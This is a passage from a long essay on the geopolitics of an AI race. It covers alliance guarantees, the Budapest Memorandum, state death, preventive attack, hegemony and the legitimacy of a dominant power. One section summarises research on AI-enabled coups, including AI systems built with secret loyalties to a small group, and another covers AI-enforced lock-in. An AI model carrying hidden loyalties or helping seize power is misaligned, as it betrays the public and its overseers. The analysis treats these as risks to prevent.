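The raw counts seem to suggest the opposite. Gerzhoy found that 12 of 27 American clients, or 44 percent, explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Lanoszka counted about thirty states that have considered getting nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had considered it, compared with only one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance.

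These counts are compatible with Bleek and Lorber's result because the United States gave guarantees mainly to states facing serious threats, and those states had the most reason to want a bomb. The Soviet figures may also reflect tighter control of allied governments rather than greater trust in Moscow, so a low rate of defiance does not show that subordinates are content.

Scholars also disagree about why allies gave way. Lanoszka questions whether threats of abandonment can work, because fear of abandonment makes allies want the bomb. He thinks a patron can best prevent nuclear ambitions by keeping conventional troops in the ally's country. Once a programme has begun, the patron's best tools for reversing it are the economic and technological goods the ally needs. Miller asks why allies started programmes at all if they could foresee American pressure, and suggests that Washington had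 no firm reputation for punishing them until the 1970s.

A patron's promise also has to deter attackers. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser report in an article for LSE (2014) that having a nuclear-armed ally is one of the best ways to prevent an attack, but that stationing the ally's nuclear weapons abroad made a negligible difference. Lanoszka's finding could also be true, because it is about how ordinary troops affect the protected state, and that state may not quite trust a treaty that its enemy believes.

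The United States kept most of these promises partly because leaving was difficult. Eisenhower wanted to bring American forces home from Europe. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that Western Europe was too weak for them to leave safely, and that building a stronger European force to replace them might have provoked the Soviet Union to attack West Germany before that force was ready. European allies understood this danger and obstructed American efforts to build up their combined strength.

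Britain and France built nuclear weapons and remained allies of the United States, so protection did not always require a state to give up its strongest means of defending itself.

### Ukraine and Libya

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, as Belenkina and Zsámboki note in *Nuclear Disarmament and the Budapest Memorandum*. It agreed to give the weapons up, and in December 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (United Nations, 1994), usually called the Budapest Memorandum. They made six commitments:

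- to respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
- not to use economic pressure to subordinate it to their own interests;
- to seek immediate help for it from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons;
- not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies;
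- to consult if anyone raised questions about these commitments.

None of the commitments in the Budapest Memorandum required anyone to defend Ukraine. The fourth was to seek Security Council action, but it covered only aggression in which an attacker used nuclear weapons, and Russia could veto any such action. The English title uses the word "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use a word that normally means "guarantees", and all three texts are equally authentic.

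Russia kept its promise to respect Ukraine's borders for a little over nineteen years, until it seized Crimea in 2014. By then it had recovered much of its strength, and its aims had changed under a different president. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October, after Russia had broken it. In 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions, though the memorandum did not oblige them to.

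*Assurances Are Not Guarantees* reports that about 30 percent of Ukrainians favoured keeping nuclear weapons in 1994. In December 2024, 73 percent wanted to restore them. That month the Ukrainian foreign ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness in strategic security decision-making" and said it would accept no substitute for NATO membership.

The nuclear weapons Ukraine gave up were not a working deterrent, because Moscow controlled the missiles' launch codes. Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain control of the weapons, probably under heavy pressure from both Russia and the United States. Some years after the loss of Crimea, the former American defence secretary Ash Carter still thought the Ukrainians had "made the right choice", according to a conference report by Harvard's Belfer Center. The more persuasive criticism is that Ukraine got too little in return.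 Japan Up Close's *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* points out that it had no commitment like NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

Libya's bargain seemed to work for several years. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to end the country's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States. The United States lifted most of its sanctions the next year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. In 2011 a revolt broke out, and Gaddafi's forces advanced on the rebels. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO planes attacked the government's army, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October.

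The governments that had welcomed Gaddafi's disarmament helped to overthrow him less than eight years later, and North Korea cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons. However, Britain and the United States had not promised to protect him from his own people, and he might have fallen even if he had kept his nuclear programme, which had been years away from a bomb.

Ukraine feared for its survival as a country, while Gaddafi made his bargain to secure his government. In an AI bargain, China's leaders would care about both. A promise of non-interference would protect them only if the leading state kept it during a revolt, when domestic pressure to intervene would be strongest. The leading state would have to keep its promise even while China's government was killing protesters, which is hard to defend morally.

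### Which states disappear

*The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal 2022) defines state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. By this definition, a state that submitted completely would count as dead, even if there was no fighting and its government stayed in office. From 1816 to 1945, a state died every three years on average. Conquest or occupation ended about a quarter of all states that existed in that period.

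In *State Death in the International System*, Fazal (2004) used event history analysis, a statistical method, to estimate how different factors affected a state's chance of dying at a given time. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others, even after Fazal allowed for their power and alliances. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. The best-known example is Poland, which Austria, Prussia and Russia divided among themselves between 1772 and 1795. A state's own power was only weakly related to its survival.

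A middle power that makes essential chips could be in a similar position if the United States and China each feared the other would gain control of its factories. If one superpower submitted, that danger would shrink. But the middle power could no longer turn to one superpower when the other demanded too much.

Commercial agreements offered little protection in the past. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, African and Asian states that had only trade deals with the colonial powers were more likely to lose their independence than states that hosted their embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Punjab, Sindh and Nagpur, and later took over all three. Trade deals showed that a powerful state could trade profitably with a country without accepting it as a sovereign equal, though they did not cause these conquests. Similarly, a country that buys access to AI may not secure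 recognition of its independence.

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and enforce. If that is right, a dominant power can make weaker states safer, including states that do not obey it. But the norm was easier for the United States to support because it had finished its own territorial expansion. According to the publisher's summary of Fazal's book on state death, conquest could return if American power or preferences changed.

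*The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, a chapter from a 2025 book by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, covers only the developing world and finds no similar fall in the death rate of recognised states there after 1945. The rate fell only for "territorial contenders", groups that hold territory without international recognition. Gleditsch, reviewing the book, notes that its definition of state death is unusual because it includes cases in which such a group replaces a government. Lemke and Fazal are therefore partly counting different things, but much of the decline that Fazal found may have come from wealthy countries.

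Powerful states also came to install new governments in weaker countries instead of annexing them, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Vietnam did in Cambodia after invading in 1978. A state can therefore continue to exist without choosing its own rulers. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) warns that annexation may return if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine and other governments recognise the transfer.

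About half of the states that have lost their independence through violence since 1816 later regained it. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of recovery, and that few occupiers achieve their long-term political aims. These findings support McMahan's view that subjection is usually temporary.

### How far the cases apply to AI

Past subordinates recovered because the power above them weakened, lost a war or became tired of ruling them. Athens fell to Sparta, and the Soviet Union could not keep up with the West. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have no rival to fear and might need little cooperation from the people it ruled. The rate at which conquered states recovered is therefore poor evidence of whether states would recover from subjection to such a power.

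Patrons also behaved well partly because they had rivals. The United States defended West Germany because losing it to the Soviet Union would have been a disaster for the United States too. But when American leaders wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, they became willing to drop their treaty with Taiwan. A dominant power with no rival would have less need to please its clients, but also less reason to abandon them in exchange for another state's help.

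The nuclear clients also kept much of their own strength. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had large armies, growing economies and other trading partners. West Germany and Japan also developed enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce material for a bomb as well as reactor fuel. In 1966, American intelligence thought West Germany could make enough material for a weapon within two years. This ability gave Washington a continuing reason to treat them well.

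A state that stopped competing in AI could try to preserve the same kind of option by keeping its chip factories, power stations and researchers. But the option would lose value each year unless the leader slowed down too, or kept sharing its discoveries, as it does in Stafford and Trager's model.

Physical possession may not give a state much leverage either. West Germany and Ukraine both had large numbers of foreign-controlled nuclear weapons on their soil. A country that hosts another state's data centres could be in the same position if the owner can lock the chips from abroad. The host could destroy the chips but not use them to defend itself.

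Each of these weaknesses becomes more serious over time. If, purely for illustration, a stronger power had a 2 percent chance of turning against a weaker one in any year, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 32 percent over nineteen years, roughly the time between the Budapest Memorandum and the seizure of Crimea, and about 64 percent over fifty. A client that can rearm or find another patron may survive such a change, but one that has lost those options needs the stronger power to stay friendly under every future government.

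The most relevant case therefore depends on how large an advantage AI gives. If China stood down but kept a nuclear force that could survive an American attack, its position might resemble Finland's, where the stronger power interfered somewhat but had a strong reason to stop short of conquest. If American AI could disarm China, the Baltic pacts would be a closer comparison. Even then, powerful countries beyond Moscow's reach could keep recognising the Baltic governments for fifty years, and China might not have that advantage.

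## Whether one dominant power could last without war

Submission might end an AI race and still lead to war. A frightened rival could attack while the leader was pulling ahead, and the leader might later have to fight to stay dominant. Scholars of international relations have long argued about both dangers, though most did not have a technology like AI in mind.

### Overtaking and war

In the power transition theory that political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958), the strongest state sets the rules, and nobody challenges it while its lead is large. War becomes likely when a country that dislikes the rules has almost caught up. Many scholars had assumed instead that equal strength keeps the peace, because neither side can count on winning. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980) by comparing the strongest powers from 1860 to 1975.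 They found major wars between these powers only in periods when one was overtaking another, and in only about half of those periods. They had roughly twenty cases, so the result is suggestive at best.

If Organski's theory is right, a leader far ahead of everyone else would bring peace, and a laggard that stood down would help by ending the contest between near-equals. But Organski described a country that industrialises and catches up over decades. An AI leader would start almost level with its rival and might pull far ahead within a few years. The rival would then be the declining state and would have the reason to strike early that Fearon and Powell describe.

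Countries sometimes let a rival overtake them without a fight. Around 1900, Britain accepted American supremacy in the Western Hemisphere. It agreed to arbitrate a border dispute with Venezuela after Washington demanded it, gave up its claim to a share in any canal across Central America, and withdrew most of its warships from the Caribbean. But these were distant interests, and Britain wanted the ships closer to home to face Germany. It also had little reason to think that the United States would threaten the British Isles. Accepting another country's lead in AI would be far harder if that country might learn to disarm its rival.

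### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three ways the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

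That second finding supports the case for submission. If the greater danger is that a leader with AGI attacks a laggard just behind it, a laggard that visibly closed its programme would remove the leader's motive to attack it. The leader would still have a motive to attack anyone else who came close.

RAND, where both researchers work, also published a longer report on preventive attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four things that it expects a government to consider:

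- what kind of shift in power is coming;
- how well an attack would work;
- what the attack would cost;
- whether war with the rival, or intolerable demands from it, will come anyway.

An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead to whoever gets it first. It is less likely if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, because a country that is behind then thinks it has time to catch up. RAND recommends dispersing and hardening data centres so that nobody can stop a programme by hitting a few buildings.

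A leading power that wants its rival to submit has to convince the rival that it cannot win, but that belief could also lead the rival to attack while it still can.

Delaney's estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* are higher: about a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it and, if China does expect this, about a 60 percent chance that it will act and delay American AI by at least six months. Together these imply about a 42 percent chance of serious Chinese interference.

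Much of Delaney's disagreement with Burdette and Demelash arises because they are estimating different things. Delaney's estimate covers cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage as well as missile strikes, and he considers the violent options much less likely. A government could think that China would probably sabotage American data centres and still think war unlikely. The larger disagreement is about what would happen after the sabotage, since it could escalate. Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

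Delaney also gives reasons why China might do nothing. It might fear American retaliation, expect to keep up by copying, or fail to notice when it had to act. Influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes offer some support for the low estimates of the likelihood of war. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of these targets belonged to a country with nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's programme before its first nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it, and the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other's programmes. But data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres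 in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

Even if China submitted, a third country might attack. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has no other way to compete.

### Whether the world needs a dominant power

According to hegemonic stability theory, other states have a reason to tolerate a power once it is dominant, because it can stabilise the world economy. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s became so deep because no country would do this. Britain no longer could, and the United States was not yet willing. Every country benefits from open markets and emergency lending, but each would rather that another country paid for them, and only a very large economy gains enough to bear the cost alone.

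The political scientist Robert Gilpin extended the argument to war. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that a state that wins a great war becomes dominant and writes the rules, which other states accept because they gain from order. In his account, this keeps the peace for a time, but the cost of defending the dominant state's position rises and its technology spreads to other countries. Eventually a challenger becomes strong enough to start another great war, which ends the state's dominance.

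The main critics think other states can maintain the order without a hegemon. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions help countries monitor one another and lead them to expect future dealings, so cheating is not worthwhile. Duncan Snidal pointed out that a few medium-sized states could share the costs, and that a hegemon strong enough to provide order can force others to pay for it and keep most of the benefits.

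A state that dominated AI could benefit everyone by funding safety research, inspecting laboratories and shutting down dangerous projects. If Keohane is right, though, several states could do these things together, and a state that was behind in AI would not need to submit to benefit. The case for a single enforcer is strongest if one secret project could cause a catastrophe, because the institutions Keohane describes rely on catching cheats and punishing them afterwards.

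### American dominance after the Cold War

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of similar strength, a situation scholars call unipolarity. Many realists expected it to end soon. States normally balance against the strongest power, so Kenneth Waltz thought other countries would build up their forces or combine to restrain the United States. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would emerge between 2000 and 2010.

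William Wohlforth disagreed in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He argued that the American lead was so large and obvious that no other government could imagine winning a contest for leadership. Wars between great powers often begin because each side overestimates its own strength, and that mistake was hard to make against the United States. Geography also helped, because the other strong countries were close to one another and far from America, so any that armed itself would alarm its neighbours first.

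No major power fought the United States in those years, but the United States often fought weaker states. Nuno Monteiro cited this record to argue against Wohlforth in *Unrest Assured* (2011). By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended, or 59 percent. Great powers spent about 16 percent of their time at war during the bipolar Cold War, and about 18 percent in earlier periods with several great powers.

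Monteiro attributes this to the position of weak states that defy the dominant power. During the Cold War, such a state could turn to the other superpower for protection, which also gave its patron a chance to restrain it. Without a patron, it has to defend itself and may seek nuclear weapons. The dominant power then has a reason to attack before the weak state gets them. Monteiro thinks this can happen even when the dominant power only wants to keep things as they are, because the weak state cannot be sure of that.

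The 59 percent figure describes one country over two decades, and another dominant power might have behaved differently. It also measures years at war, not deaths, and the earlier periods include both world wars. Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, since Wohlforth is chiefly concerned with war between great powers and Monteiro with war against weak ones.

Wohlforth's argument is encouraging for a near-equal rival, but Monteiro's is more relevant to a small state that did not want to obey. A power that dominated through AI would probably forbid others to build the most advanced systems, and any government that feared the dominant power would be tempted to build them in secret. That power might then attack on suspicion, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

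The realists were partly right about how long the American lead would last. China grew into a rival, somewhat later than Layne predicted, and Segal already describes the AI world as bipolar. But China rose mainly through economic growth, and no grand coalition formed against the United States. Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued as late as 2023 that American dominance had shrunk but not ended.

### When balancing fails

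Realists drew their confidence in balancing mostly from modern Europe, where coalitions stopped Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. For *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth and eight other scholars commissioned eight case studies of state systems, most of them ancient or non-European, which together covered more than two thousand years. In several cases, one power conquered or subdued the rest, so the results did not fit any theory in which state systems tend towards a balance.

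Threatened states often tried to form alliances, but each hoped that others would do the fighting, and some could not tell in time which neighbour was the real danger. In ancient China, the state of Qin bribed and divided the alliances against it, then conquered its last six major rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Assyria and Rome also defeated their opponents piecemeal.

Wohlforth and colleagues put more weight on two other causes to explain why one power failed to take over or soon lost control. Some conquerors could not administer what they had taken, so their victories did not make them much stronger. In other cases, new states joined the system from outside and upset the hegemony.

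AI could weaken both limits, since a conqueror might need few local officials and a power that ruled the whole world would have no outsiders to fear. Middle powers should therefore not rely on a coalition forming against an AI leader.

A conqueror's reign could be short. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, only fifteen years after it unified China, in a revolt against its harsh rule. The Han dynasty soon reunited most of the country, so the Qin's former subjects did not regain their old independence.

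### How AI could make dominance permanent

Even a far stronger state may give up a war because its people tire of it. The American economy was more than a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's, yet the United States withdrew in 2021 after twenty years of fighting, and the Taliban returned to power. The US government could have stayed but decided the war was no longer worth it. If machines did the fighting, a dominant power would lose fewer of its own people and might keep fighting much longer.

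The dominant power could also use AI to watch its subjects. Past police states collected more recordings and reports than their officers could review, but AI could review nearly all of them and identify opponents before they organised. An automated army would then carry out the dominant power's orders even if the population considered them illegitimate.

Regimes have often ended because a ruler died or the successors changed their minds. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could remove this source of change too. A government could store an exact digital copy of an AI that understood and shared its aims. It could then make many copies, compare them with the original from time to time, and replace any that had drifted. Finnveden and colleagues think that such a government, if it controlled the world, could pursue the same aims for millions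 of years. They assume that developers can reliably give an AI those aims, which nobody yet knows how to do.

A growing lead in research would also help the dominant power stay ahead. If AI sped up research tenfold, a country four months behind would lack 40 months of progress at the old pace.

### Nuclear weapons and the size of the lead

To dominate a nuclear power completely, the leader would have to be able to disarm it. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could. A government can keep its nuclear command systems off any network hackers could reach. Tiny drones might jam missile launchers before a war, but they would probably miss some, which might leave dozens of warheads. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI would make it easier to find submarines and mobile missiles, but that the defender could also use AI to hide them.

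The following figures show why an almost perfect attack is not good enough. Suppose a country has 200 nuclear launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers that survive on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

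An attacker that found a weakness shared by many launchers, such as a flaw in the command system, could disable them at once and do better than these numbers. But it would have to be sure of the flaw without testing it.

Delaney also distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with a decisive advantage would be almost certain to get its way, but might still suffer heavy losses. Only an "overwhelming" advantage would also keep its losses low. With a merely decisive advantage, the United States might prefer to enjoy its economic growth and leave China alone, especially if a few Chinese missiles could still reach American cities.

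Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that nuclear weapons are central to keeping dominance stable. A major power that can destroy any attacker does not need to match the strongest state's army, so it can tolerate that state's dominance as long as its own economy is not held back. AI that threatened to defeat nuclear deterrence would remove this security. A dominant state might therefore last for decades in peace if it were content with a partial advantage, but trying to make its dominance complete would give every other nuclear power a reason to stop it.

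Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain and keep a lead large enough for hegemony. Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months, though they spend far less. Drexel recalls that many of the people who built the atomic bomb expected a lasting American advantage, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. The small gap between open-weight and closed models also suggests that a large lead would be hard to keep.

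Unlike a stock of atomic bombs, good AI helps people design better AI, which weakens the comparison between the two. The short lag is also partly due to distillation and published research, both of which the American government could restrict if it wanted to widen the gap. Even with an identical model, China would not be equal, because on Segal's figures for computing power it could run only about a fifth as many copies.

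Accidents and misuse could also erode a lead. RAND (2026) divides national competition in AI into five races, including the races to develop AGI, to turn AI into military power and to adopt it across the economy. According to the paper, damaging AI incidents may become a lasting problem, so a country's gain from AI will depend on how far the benefits exceed the harm from accidents and misuse. A country that reached AGI first but then suffered repeated disasters could lose ground to a slower, more careful one. Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AI takes, instead of planning on victory.

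### The cost of staying ahead

In their *Foreign Affairs* essay of October 2026, Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt argue that a dominant power could exhaust itself. They think the United States and China have built a new kind of empire, in which other countries depend on them for AI models, chips and capital. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises their warning that empires fall less often to invaders than to the effort of defending their possessions, which uses up their money, their subjects' consent or the loyalty of their elites. This used to take a century or more, but it could now happen much faster.

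They expect these empires to rule largely without conquest. According to Huxiu, they compare AI to the coaling stations, canals, telegraph cables and banks through which nineteenth-century Britain controlled world trade. The centre can switch access to chips or models on and off. They also say that the most durable empires worked with local elites, while those that relied heavily on force tended not to last.

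*Гегемония в кредит* (Ferguson, 2026), a Russian translation of the essay, uses Britain as its main warning and HMS *Dreadnought*, the battleship of 1906, as its example. The ship was so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's battle fleet obsolete, which gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain had to pay for a naval race just as it was introducing old-age pensions, and after two world wars it sold imperial assets to pay its debts. An AI leader could similarly erase its own advantage if it discovered a much cheaper way to build powerful systems and others learned of it.

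The essay describes a trilemma in which a great power can seldom afford to lead in technology, defend allies around the world and give its citizens generous welfare all at once. *Ferguson's Law* (Ferguson, 2025) proposes that a great power that spends more on servicing its debts than on defence risks losing its great-power status. The United States crossed that line in 2024, when it spent about $881 billion on interest and $874 billion on defence. Fortune (2026) reports that Ferguson's historical cases include Habsburg Spain and Bourbon France.

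The economist Andrew Watt objects that these comparisons confuse money with real resources. A government that borrows in a currency it issues itself can always make the payments, so Watt thinks American debt calls for prudent policy but is not a crushing burden. On this view, a shortage of real resources such as electricity could hold the United States back, and China has plenty of electricity. Semafor, however, cites analysts who expect the debt to reduce Washington's influence abroad. China has debt problems too, though one columnist thought its government was more willing to make its people bear the hardship.

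The fiscal argument is more persuasive when applied to the race itself than to the period after it. High borrowing costs could slow the construction of data centres and power stations now. If the winner's AI then made its economy ten times larger, a debt that had equalled a year's output would equal only about a tenth of a year's output. A government could still run short of revenue if it depended on taxing wages and AI had replaced many workers. For a laggard that expects the leader to run out of money, it therefore matters whether this would happen before or after the leader gained a decisive advantage.

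### A seizure of power from within

A dominant power might survive every foreign challenge and still be taken over by a few of its own people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how this could happen. People who try to seize a government normally need help from many others, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but the troops they had counted on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove the need for their help.

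Davidson and colleagues are worried about three developments. A head of state could insist that military and government AI obey one person instead of the law. A developer could build secret loyalties into a system, and every office that used the system would get a copy with those loyalties. A handful of people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack far better than anyone who opposed them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with a coup, that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole use of the most powerful systems.

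The plotters could work for AI companies rather than for the government or the military. Segal reports that the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. The most capable systems therefore appear first inside companies, where a few executives and engineers may have access to them before any official does.

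Submission to a single AI power might make an AI-enabled coup less likely. If two rival states each had a 5 percent chance of such a coup, the chance of a coup in at least one of them would be nearly 10 percent. But a coup in one of two rival states would leave the other able to resist the new rulers. If one state already dominated the world, whoever seized it would take over the rest of the world too, including the countries that had submitted because they trusted the old government's laws and promises.

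## Whether rule by one power could be legitimate

Countries that had submitted to a lawful foreign government might be forced to obey plotters who overthrew it, but few people would say those countries owed the plotters obedience. Even without a coup, a dominant power could keep the peace for centuries and still have no right to rule.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right. Obedience doesn't prove either kind of legitimacy, since people may obey only because they are afraid. Estonians, for example, obeyed Moscow for decades under an annexation that many countries never recognised.

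A dominant power would have practical reasons to want people to believe its rule is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber thought such belief makes a social order more stable than self-interest or habit does. He traced the belief to tradition, faith in a leader or trust in the law. A state that had just won an AI race could not appeal to tradition, so it would have to rely mostly on law. If engineers abroad thought its rules were legitimate, they might report a secret AI project that its inspectors had missed.

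People's belief that a ruler is legitimate is weak evidence of a right to rule if the ruler produced that belief. The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a ruler's justification does not count if the ruler's own coercive power brought it about. A state that controlled the AI models through which most people learned about the world could easily produce such acceptance.

### Consent under threat

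The English philosopher John Locke held in the seventeenth century that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it. A laggard that signed an agreement to stand down would have consented in some sense, but out of fear. Hobbes thought that a promise made out of fear was still binding. But David Hume, in the eighteenth century, thought that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's authority merely by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

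But people do make binding commitments to avoid something terrible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) mentions people who pay for health insurance and combatants who promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them. The combatants' promise may bind them even though the enemy caused the danger, because nobody would accept a surrender if those who surrendered were free to start shooting again. They promise only to stop fighting, and a laggard's promise to close its AI programme is similar and may well be binding. The laggard would have a much stronger case for setting aside a further promise to obey whatever the leader ordered later.

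Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. If the state leading an AI race threatened to bomb a lagging state's data centres, it could not hold that state to the resulting treaty. The rule does not void a treaty that the lagging state signs only because it fears its rival's growing lead.

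Buchanan and Keohane set a stricter standard. They hold that consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary, and they doubt that a weak democracy joins the World Trade Organization voluntarily when staying out would harm it so much. A middle power forced to choose between obedience and losing access to the best AI might act even less voluntarily. Buchanan and Keohane also argue that an undemocratic government that systematically violates its citizens' rights has no legitimacy to pass on. If they are right, the Chinese Communist Party's consent could not by itself give the United States a right to rule people in China. But they would not let such governments veto a valuable institution either, because they presume that an institution is illegitimate only if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights.

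Even an elected government might not have the right to give up its people's self-government. In 1933 Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion, could not pay its debts, and its legislature voted to hand power to a commission that Britain would appoint. Voters could not choose their form of government until 1948, when they narrowly decided to join Canada.

Locke also argued that parents cannot bind their children by any agreement, so each person has to consent on reaching adulthood. He counted continued residence as tacit consent. The philosopher A. John Simmons replies that an act counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way and refusing is not too burdensome. Someone who rejects a government today can in principle emigrate, but people born under a power that ruled the whole world could not escape its rule by moving.

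Hume thought governments did not need consent, because people owe obedience to a government that brings them enough public benefit. On that view, a dominant power's right to police AI would depend on how well it did so.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another", and answers that a legitimate authority serves the people under it. According to his "normal justification thesis", a party normally has authority over others if they would probably act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a government already has reason to protect its citizens from dangerous AI. If it would do this better by obeying a foreign inspectorate, the inspectorate has authority over it on that matter, and the government should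 generally follow the inspectorate's orders without reconsidering each case.

Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed AI projects are dangerous. A country acting alone would stop 6 of the dangerous projects and 5 harmless ones. The dominant power would stop 9 of the dangerous projects but also 30 harmless ones, partly to protect its own companies. By obeying, the country would prevent 3 more dangerous projects and lose 25 more harmless ones. Obeying is worthwhile if a dangerous project does more than about eight times as much harm as stopping a harmless one, which it easily would if it risked a global catastrophe.

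Even a self-interested ruler could therefore pass Raz's main test. But Raz also held that authorities should base their orders on reasons that apply to their subjects, and the ruler's wish to protect its own companies is not such a reason. The country would have grounds to refuse bans made for that purpose, if it could tell them apart from the others.

Raz thought a government could have authority over some people and subjects but not others. For example, a pharmacologist who knows more about drugs than the government might not be under its authority on drug safety. Britain, whose AISI tests models, might need less direction on testing than most countries. It would still need common rules wherever safety depended on every country doing the same thing.

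Raz also made an exception for matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. A foreign power might know better than a country's voters which party would govern well, but that would not entitle it to choose for them. Raz's view could therefore support authority over the training of dangerous models and the chips used to train them, but not over a country's schools, taxes or elections.

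States may be unable to check whether a dominant power passes Raz's test for legitimate authority. In *The Service Conception*, Kirby asks whether Raz assumes that subjects must also have a reliable belief that the authority passes. If they must, a dominant power that kept its safety methods secret would lack authority over states that could not assess them, however good the methods were.

Other critics deny that good results are enough to make rule legitimate. Simmons imagines a state that annexes another's territory against its people's will and then governs them justly. Many people feel that the state still has no right to rule there. One reply is that real annexations almost always bring injustice and violence, which may influence how people react to the imagined case. The political theorist Anna Stilz thinks the feeling has a sound basis, because people have an interest in living under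 institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities.

Simmons also argues that a general duty to support just institutions does not bind anyone to a particular one. Someone with a duty to help protect human rights does not therefore owe dues to Amnesty International. By the same reasoning, a laggard that closed its dangerous projects and let an international body inspect its laboratories might have done its part. To claim the laggard's obedience as well, the leader would have to show that no other arrangement could prevent a catastrophe.

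### Domination by a kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit would object to a dominant power even if it governed well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but he is unfree because he depends on the master's good will. He will probably learn to flatter his master and avoid giving offence, much as Finnish politicians learned not to criticise Moscow.

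By this standard, a dominant power that had kept every promise would still dominate other states if nothing could stop it from breaking one. But Pettit thinks a government can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share equally in controlling it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he suggests that citizens should be able to regard a decision that goes against them as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will. A country forced to close its AI laboratory could see this as tough luck if it had helped write the rules and they also applied to the dominant power's laboratories.

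Pettit extends the idea to relations between states, but he is mainly concerned with states that represent their people. Some of his critics would protect every state from domination. An outside power that dominates a dictatorship does not necessarily free the people there, who may end up subject to both the dictator and the outside power.

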